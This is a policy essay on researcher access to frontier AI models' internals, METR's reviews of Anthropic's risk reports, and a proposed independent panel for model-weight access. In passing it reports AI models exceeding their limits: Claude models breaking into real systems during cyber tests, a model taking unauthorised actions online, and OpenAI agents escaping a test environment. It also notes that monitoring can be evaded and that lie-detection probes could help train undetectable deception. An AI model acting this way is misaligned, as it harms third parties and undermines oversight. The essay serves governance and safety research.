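A scientist who wants to study the inside of a frontier AI model usually has to ask the company that built it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas a geneticist who wants data from dbGaP applies to a committee under published rules. The company's answer depends on who is asking and how much access to the model's internals the research requires.

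### From questions to weights

The shallowest form of access, which auditors call black-box access, only lets researchers send text to the model and read its answers. A team can use it to test for dangerous abilities, for example by giving the model hacking exercises on practice computers and counting how many it completes. The public version might refuse the exercises, so evaluators often need a special version. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), models in cybersecurity tests normally run without the safeguards that ship with released versions.

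Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The researcher uploads the examples, the developer's computers adjust the weights, and the researcher queries the altered model without receiving the weights. Researchers need fine-tuning to test how easily a model's safety training can be undone. They might train the model on a few hundred answers to questions it would normally refuse, then check whether it still refuses other such questions.

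Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from a question to an answer. They change with each question, while the weights stay the same. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can detect when someone is testing it. The model's answers might not show this, so the researcher records its activations during obvious tests and during ordinary requests, trains a simple program to tell the two sets apart, and tries the program on new cases. In principle, the developer could provide the activations through an interface without releasing the weights.

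Some projects need access to the weights. For example, a researcher studying how easily a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards has to be free to try any training method, delete parts of the network or edit individual weights, because the thief would not be limited to the developer's fine-tuning service. The researcher could do this on the developer's computers without taking a copy away, much as health researchers work in a secure research environment.

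*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes full activations, weights and the model's architecture as white-box access. It puts source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and an outsider can have extensive access of one kind but little of the other.

### Who decides

No panel independent of the developer appears to decide who may work with a frontier model's private weights. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access as still dependent on the developer's discretion, and white-box access as highly limited. Under the arrangements Anthropic has announced since then, the company still chooses which outsiders get access. No one has to make that choice for published weights, because anyone can download them.

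Developers have run application schemes for researchers before. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) gives GPT-3 as an early example of a model with a programme for academics, government and civil society. In 2023 Meta went further and sent the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it approved. The Verge reported that someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. Meta had reviewed the applicants but, like UK Biobank, could not control the copies once researchers had downloaded them.

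Government institutes get access through agreements with developers. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST announced that its AI safety institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has had access that ordinary customers don't get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately connected it to the internet. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems.

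Private evaluators negotiate their own terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by mid-October 2026 the company was giving "employee-like access" to some staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

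Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and it interprets independence as ruling out owning Anthropic shares. But it picks the evaluators itself, and it pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

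Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that pledge and still choose its own auditors and evaluators. Outsiders can't always learn whom it chose. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors.

Developers have some reason to be selective about who gets access, because an evaluator can do damage with it. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems four times. Anthropic traced all four break-ins to tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the partner's test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that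 attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

But sharing records with an outsider also helped Anthropic find one of the four incidents. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It came across the transcripts containing the fourth while assembling material for METR.

### What METR saw and what the public saw

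Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and it removes some passages from the public version. METR has been reading the fuller versions since 2025. For a pilot review that year, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no".

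METR published two assessments in autumn 2026 under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

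| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research speed assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal version of the August risk report | The private risk report, scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with staff |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact information that was not public |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

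In the October review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

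The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring misses some of the models' work and can be disabled in simple ways. It omits the specific weaknesses, which is sensible because a model or an employee could use the details to avoid detection. But someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression, and without METR's review could not have known that.

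*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar example from the November assessment. Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

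Anthropic said its redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could not publish the redacted evidence, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. It had less power over the November assessment, for which METR had seen much more, but removed a great deal. A reviewer who sees only a report has less confidential information to reveal, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of how open a developer has been.

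Even the November access was mostly to information about the models. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for evidence. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. This arrangement works for checking a company's claims about itself, but it would not let a scientist run the activation or theft experiments described above.

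Other developers have accepted similar reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside the companies could get out of control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

### Proposals to change who decides

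Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed leaving the developer in charge of access. It recommended cloud services over handing out software, partly because they give the developer more control over how people use a model. Most later proposals are meant to make the developer's choices less arbitrary, and a few would give part of the decision to someone else.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that poor access often limited research and that needs varied greatly between fields, so they proposed research interfaces that would give each project the minimum access it required. This resembles the old UK Biobank policy of releasing only the data needed to answer a stated question. A year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* concluded that existing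 interfaces were still too shallow and inflexible for much outside research.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) dealt with researchers who already had accounts. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break its terms of service, and some researchers feared that the company would suspend or sue them. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to do this to researchers acting in good faith. They also suggested that trusted outside organisations, such as universities, could vet the researchers, and that someone independent could review appeals against suspension. Outsiders would then make part of the decision about who gets protection, but the proposal doesn't cover access to model weights.

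*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) proposes that developers continue to decide who gets access to their models but set out how they decide. Researchers could then at least check whether a company had followed its own procedure, as they can with a health data committee's written rules.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines three levels of access for evaluators, each combining access to the model with information about it. They range from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper suggests the highest level for models that are a large step beyond earlier ones, or when a decision to release a model depends on the results. It treats the time evaluators have as a separate question, since deep access is of little use to a team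 that has only a few days. The levels could help a developer or a panel decide how much access to grant, but they don't settle which of the two should decide.

Biological AI tools, some of which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, raise a problem closer to that of health data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would restrict the riskiest tools to validated users. Developers would work with biosecurity experts and others to apply a tiered risk framework. The proposal also gives funders some influence by suggesting that they offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the procedures. Data access committees already check that users are who they claim to be, but NTI's recommendations give the main role to developers.

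### Bills in Congress

A law could take some of these decisions away from developers. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

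By early December Trahan had revised the bill, and Congress had two other major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

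These proposals would mainly give access to auditors and officials, who would check a company on behalf of the public. A university scientist studying how models work might still have to ask the developer for access.

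## Which features would suit a panel for model weights

No panel for access to model weights exists yet, so nobody can measure how well one works. Health data committees provide evidence about some of the features such a panel would need. The best guide to the others is how model weights differ from health records.

### How weights differ from health records

A stolen health dataset can expose the people in it, but its uses are limited to the information it records. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, train away its safeguards and use it for any task it can do, and the developer can't switch it off. Weights are easier to manage in one respect, though, because a model matters less as newer ones overtake it, while a genome stays sensitive for a lifetime. A panel could therefore relax its limits on older models.

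The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the security risks of giving outsiders access to frontier models. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft, and changing them as the riskiest kind of access overall. They describe these ratings, which are expert judgements, as indicative. Google supported the work. The paper also puts activations and weights in one category, although someone who steals only activations cannot run the model.

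Health data committees mainly protect people who agreed to take part in research, and the consent form records what they agreed to. If a criminal used a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims would be patients who had never dealt with the developer. A panel would have no consent form from them to consult, so its members would have to estimate how likely and how serious such harm is.

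UK Biobank is rarely the subject of the research it approves, but an AI developer often would be, because a study of deception in a model is also a study of the developer's product. The developer also has real trade secrets that are hard to separate from the evidence. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person who knew of past dealings with AI companies said that the companies' crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. This overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

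A health data committee can recruit from a large pool of scientists and doctors who have never worked for the data holder. Far fewer people understand how a frontier model works internally, and many of them have worked for a developer or depend on one for access. For example, MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who launched the audit institute AVERI, used to lead teams at OpenAI. Such experience is useful, but *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

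### Ten features

The table gives a verdict on each feature of the health committees. Verdicts marked "Inference" are based on the differences between weights and health data, and no committee's record confirms them.

| Feature | Does it carry over? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chair and majority | With a stricter test of independence | Meetings of NHS England's group; the test is an inference |
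| Holder's staff | As advisers, not members | NHS England's group in 2023–24 |
| Lay members | With a different job | Mostly inference |
| Review against preset limits | Not in its present form, because weights have no consent forms | The NIH committees' dependence on consent |
| Precedents for routine cases | Only for shallow access | IGARD's check of staff approvals |
| Declared interests | With more to declare | NHS England's minutes; the additions are an inference |
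| Published minutes | With a delayed security annex | Proposals for health data, and METR's reviews |
| Register of approved projects | Unchanged | All three health arrangements publish one |
| Appeals | Only as proposed, since practice is weak | UK Biobank's rules and published proposals |
| Audit after approval | With activity logs instead of declarations | UK Biobank's breach and NIH's incidents |

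### Who should sit on the panel

NHS England counts members as independent if they have no other job with it. But a developer can also influence people it doesn't employ, by giving them shares, research grants, computing time or the access that their next paper depends on. A stricter test might exclude anyone who had taken money, shares or computing time from a frontier developer in the past two years. The two years is a guess, because nobody has settled on a standard. In its *Call for participants* (June 2026), the European Commission asked experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

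A strict independence test would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, but only two or three members need that knowledge. A lawyer can chair the panel, as one chaired UK Biobank's Access Committee, and a security engineer from a bank could judge whether a research platform is safe. If an application needs an expert who has ties to a developer, the panel can let that expert advise but not vote, as the NIH committees do with outside consultants.

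Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone from working inside more than one lab at a time. Such a rule makes sense for people who see a company's secrets every day, but extending it to panel members, who would mostly see applications, would worsen the shortage.

The panel's funding could undermine its independence even if every member passed the test. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. No single company could then punish the panel by withdrawing its money, but the companies together still could. A panel hosted by an industry standards body would have the same weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating such a body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s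 Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

A government host would not satisfy everyone either. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, may do rigorous work but is not independent of industry influence. The closest precedent in health research is probably UK10K, which sent outside applications to a committee that the Wellcome Trust already ran. A research funder with no stake in any developer and a budget fixed for several years would be a reasonable host, though nobody has tested this for AI.

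Independent members also have to be a majority of those present when the panel decides. NHS England's group can't form a quorum without NHS England's own staff, and when only three outside members attend, they may not be a majority. A weight access panel can avoid both problems by giving the developer's staff no vote and not counting them toward the quorum.

The panel would still need the developer's staff at its meetings, because only they know what a file would reveal about the model's design or whether the research platform could run an experiment. NHS England's staff raised useful points in 2023–24, before they became members of its group. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends two practices from other industries, appointing a liaison and separating duties. The liaison should therefore not come from a team whose work researchers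 might criticise. The developer's staff should also leave before members form a view, which NHS England's staff did not have to do.

Lay members would represent the people who might be harmed if a model escaped, since there are no research participants. The evidence that lay members change decisions on individual health requests is weak. The Mayo Clinic's community board did influence general policy, so lay members of a weight access panel would probably help most when the panel writes its rules. The case for also letting them vote on applications is that if outsiders bear the risk, it is fair for some of them to help decide how much of it to accept.

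### Limits and routine cases

The NIH committees' narrow test depends on consent forms, so a panel for model weights would need another written document to use in their place. That document could list the kinds of access available, what each requires, and what nobody may do, such as take a copy of the weights or publish working instructions for a weapon.

The developer should help write this list but should not control it. A university can set unnecessarily strict limits that the NIH committees must follow, and a developer with similar power could rule out whole subjects, such as deception. The limits should therefore cover methods and outputs, where the security risk lies, and leave the choice of subject to researchers. This is an inference from the NIH arrangement. Some subjects, such as designing pathogens, would still need special treatment.

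A panel that met weekly could probably decide on applications within a week or two if applicants sent complete forms. The committee for GAIN, an early dbGaP collection, was typically that fast. Delay is the usual objection to committees, and it matters more for model weights because a developer may replace its best model within months.

Precedents would save more time, but staff can misapply them, as NHS Digital's staff often did, and a mistake that released a model's weights would be irreversible. The panel should therefore limit precedents to requests such as repeating an approved experiment, with the same access, on a new version of a model that is no more dangerous than the old one. The panel's own staff should apply them, because the developer's staff would have an interest in the result. The panel should not adopt NHS Digital's broadest precedent, which let one executive approve anything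 without advice. Two panel members could deal with an emergency by phone.

### Interests, records, appeals and audit

A weight access panel should record declared interests, as NHS England's group does. Members would also have to declare shares, grants, free computing, job offers and links to rival developers. The panel should explain why a declared link does or doesn't matter, which NHS England's group rarely does in its minutes.

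Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing minutes for a model weights panel than for a health data committee. An entry that explained why a platform was unsafe could show an attacker how to get in. Hurel and colleagues point out that safety test results can also reveal a model's known weaknesses and defences. Even Shabani and colleagues, who wanted health committees to keep a public log, thought security could justify a reasonable delay before publication. A panel could publish its reasons at once and put the sensitive details in an annex with a fixed release date. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a precedent for stating openly that something has been withheld.

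The panel can copy the register of approved projects unchanged, because outsiders can check papers against it in any field. It should also list refused applications, which UK Biobank and NIH don't publish, because if a developer disliked criticism, the evidence would mainly be in the projects it turned down.

Appeals are a weak point of the health committees, and the independent appeal body that Shabani and colleagues proposed would be a better model. For AI, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated access programme and a fast track for researchers' appeals. An appeal body might need the same scarce experts as the panel, but it would need fewer if it reviewed only whether the panel had followed its rules and given adequate reasons, which a lawyer and one scientist could judge.

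Audit could work better for model weights than it has for health data. NHS England's audit of UK Biobank relied largely on researchers' own descriptions of their work. If the model stays on a hosted platform, the operator can log every request a researcher makes. However, UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) warns that the records from its platform, which go back to mid-2024, may be incomplete. The panel should therefore ask for a test of the logs before a project starts.

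### Who should have the final say

A developer with the final say over access could block research that might embarrass it. No public record shows how often this happens, because no developer publishes the requests it refuses. But there is evidence that developers limit scrutiny in other ways. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

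Developers have also sought control over publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition, had set out its own conditions in an open letter. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, contact with the company's board and the same access that internal assessors have. A panel could enforce such terms if its decisions bound the developer.

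The case for a developer's veto is that the developer would bear the consequences of the panel's mistakes. If an approved researcher leaked the weights, the developer would lose much of its investment and would probably face the lawsuits. Developers also already have legal duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents under California's SB 53. A panel with no such duties might take risks with the developer's property and the public's safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, supports outside assessments that are secure and fit for purpose, but only "where appropriate", which leaves developers room to refuse.

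A developer could also decline to join, a danger that Cheah and Piasecki saw with health data. Few laws would prevent this. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028, but the law concerns compliance, not university research. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised outside evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internals where appropriate, but according to Hurel and colleagues, nobody has defined what that means in practice.

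A committee can also have formal authority without having the final say. *'Pop-Up' Governance* describes how UK10K gave its specialist committees authority over their own areas, including data access. But a management committee of the project's research leaders had the final say on anything contentious. A developer could similarly call a panel's decisions binding while reserving every difficult case for itself.

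In a middle course, the panel advises and the developer decides, but the developer must publish its reasons whenever it overrules the panel. NHS Digital did part of this by telling IGARD when it overruled the group's advice. Three kinds of refusal show how well the arrangement might work.

If a developer rejected a study because it expected bad publicity, it would have to give some other reason in public, and experts could say whether they believed it. The requirement to publish reasons works well in this case, provided someone reads them.

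The developer might instead have found a flaw in its research platform that it hasn't fixed yet. It can't publish the details, so it can only give "security" as its reason for refusing, and a developer with something to hide would give the same reason. A panel member with security expertise could read the full explanation in confidence and state publicly whether it justified the refusal.

A developer could also get around the rule by never answering, so the rule needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which the panel records the case as refused without reasons. The panel should also publish a running count of refusals without needing the developer's approval, unlike NHS England's group, which needs approval for its annual report.

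For a voluntary scheme, the best available compromise on access seems to be to let the developer veto requests but require published reasons, which would discourage unjustified vetoes. Findings carry less risk than a copy of the model, so a developer could accept UK Biobank's terms for publication, which require two weeks' notice of a paper and give no veto, with a short list of security details that researchers must leave out. If a law later requires developers to admit researchers, the panel's decisions on access should become binding, and the law would have to settle who pays if an approved researcher causes a leak.

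### A worked example

Suppose three university researchers want to find out whether a frontier model's activations show when it is lying. They would train a probe, a small program that predicts from the activations whether a reply is honest, and test it on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. They ask for the activations from every layer and a copy of the weights, because they have both when they work with open models.

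The panel has seven voting members: a lawyer as chair, two specialists in how models work, a security engineer, an ethicist and two lay members. Five make a quorum, which must include the chair or a deputy, a model specialist, the security engineer and a lay member. The developer sends a liaison and a security officer, who answer questions but don't vote.

| Member | Main question | Effect on the application |
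|---|---|---|
| Chair | Would the developer raise the same objections to a study likely to flatter it? | Sets aside an objection about reputation |
| Model specialist | What is the least access that could answer the question? | Removes the copy of the weights and most of the layers |
| Security engineer | What could leave the platform, and what could someone do with it? | Limits the size of exports and delays release of the probe |
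| Ethicist | Do the test questions involve real people or dangerous instructions? | Removes questions about making weapons |
| Lay member | If the model lies to its users, when will they find out? | Sets a deadline for publication |

The model specialist's question is the hardest. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* recommends giving researchers "minimal sufficient access", but somebody has to work out what is sufficient for each study. Goyal and colleagues offer some evidence on what is sufficient for detecting lies. They trained probes on honest and dishonest replies from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the size of the probe, the number of replies it learned from (between 100 and 3,000 per model) and the information it received from the model. They started with the text alone, then added the probabilities of the words, then the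 activations one layer at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output.

Only the first layer of activations made a crucial difference. More replies and larger probes helped modestly. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, deeper access did not always help, but a larger probe still did. The text alone is a poor basis for the study, because in earlier research on the same collection of lies, detectors often failed when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie.

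The panel therefore supports giving the researchers activations from one layer, but not a copy of the weights. It should not treat this as final, because the four models were smaller than today's frontier models and a better probe might make more use of the deeper layers. If the first results are poor, the researchers can ask for more layers, and the chair and a model specialist can decide within a week.

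A different question might justify much deeper access. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. In Goyal and colleagues' own tests, some resources could substitute for others. For an audit of whether a simple classifier treats two groups equally, extra data and computing mattered more than access to its internals. A developer that wanted to protect its model's internals could fairly offer more queries for that kind of audit, but that would not be enough for the study of lies.

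Even the reduced access would be more than outside evaluators usually get now. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, notes that they typically can't examine activations.

The public record of the decision might look like this. All its details are invented.

| Entry | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Application | 2027-014. Three researchers, named in the register. Can a model's activations reveal unfamiliar kinds of lies? |
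| Requested | Activations from all layers and a copy of the weights |
| Advice | The panel supports access to one layer of activations, for up to 6,000 replies over six months. It does not support a copy of the weights, because the study does not need one. |
| Present | Chair, one model specialist, security engineer, ethicist, one lay member. Two developer staff answered questions and left before the discussion. |
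| Interests | The model specialist wrote a paper with one applicant in 2019. The panel allowed the specialist to vote because they have not worked together since. |
| Conditions | The researchers work only on the hosted platform, each with a personal security key. Access ends automatically on 31 August. A checker inspects every file before it leaves. The developer sees the paper two weeks before publication and cannot veto it. The team publishes within six months of finishing. |
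| Dissent | The lay member wanted publication within three months. |
| Developer's decision | Accepts the advice, but wants its security staff to read the researchers' prompts in order to detect intruders. |
| Panel's reply | The staff can detect intruders from the timing and volume of requests. The panel asks the developer to reconsider. |
| Security annex | Two pages on weaknesses in the platform, plus the finished probe. The panel will release them on 1 March 2028 or publish its reasons for a longer delay. |

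The annex includes the probe because someone might use it to train a model to lie without detection. That risk is speculative, which is a reason to delay the release rather than cancel it. Having a fixed release date matters more than the exact length of the delay, because the panel would have to defend any extension in public.

The dispute about prompts is realistic, because a developer that can read a researcher's test questions could train its next model to pass them. MINT describes an August 2026 pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The panel's request therefore seems technically possible for at least some tests. Studies that collect activations may be harder to hide from the company whose computers produce them.

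### Why approval is not enough

The panel in this example could judge the three researchers and their plan, but it couldn't stop one of them from lending out an account. In UK Biobank's 2026 breach, the projects were approved, but nobody checked the files that left the platform. If model weights left a platform unchecked, noticing even a day later would be too late.

Hurel and colleagues recommend platforms that don't allow exports, logs of each session, and credentials that expire automatically. They warn that stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose make every other risk worse. But a research team has to take its results away, so the platform can't block every export, and the panel also needs output checking.

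Model weights are easier to keep on the platform than UK Biobank's health records were, because models are so large. A disguised table of health records can look much like a table of results. The largest model in the study by Goyal and colleagues has 72 billion parameters, which take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. Their largest probe for detecting lies had 30,000 parameters, or about 120 kilobytes at four bytes each. If the platform let the team export 10 megabytes a month, the probe would fit within the limit, but copying the whole model would take 1,200 years.

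A size limit doesn't protect small secrets, such as a description of the model's design or a method for defeating its safeguards, so a person would still have to read what researchers take out. It also doesn't fully prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with large numbers of automated queries. The 6,000 replies in the example are probably far too few to copy a frontier model this way, but the platform should enforce the limit rather than rely on researchers to keep to it.

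A panel for model weights should be able to check exports by hand, which UK Biobank thought would take too many staff. The panel would probably approve a few dozen projects a year at first, and a handful of checkers could review the exports from that many.
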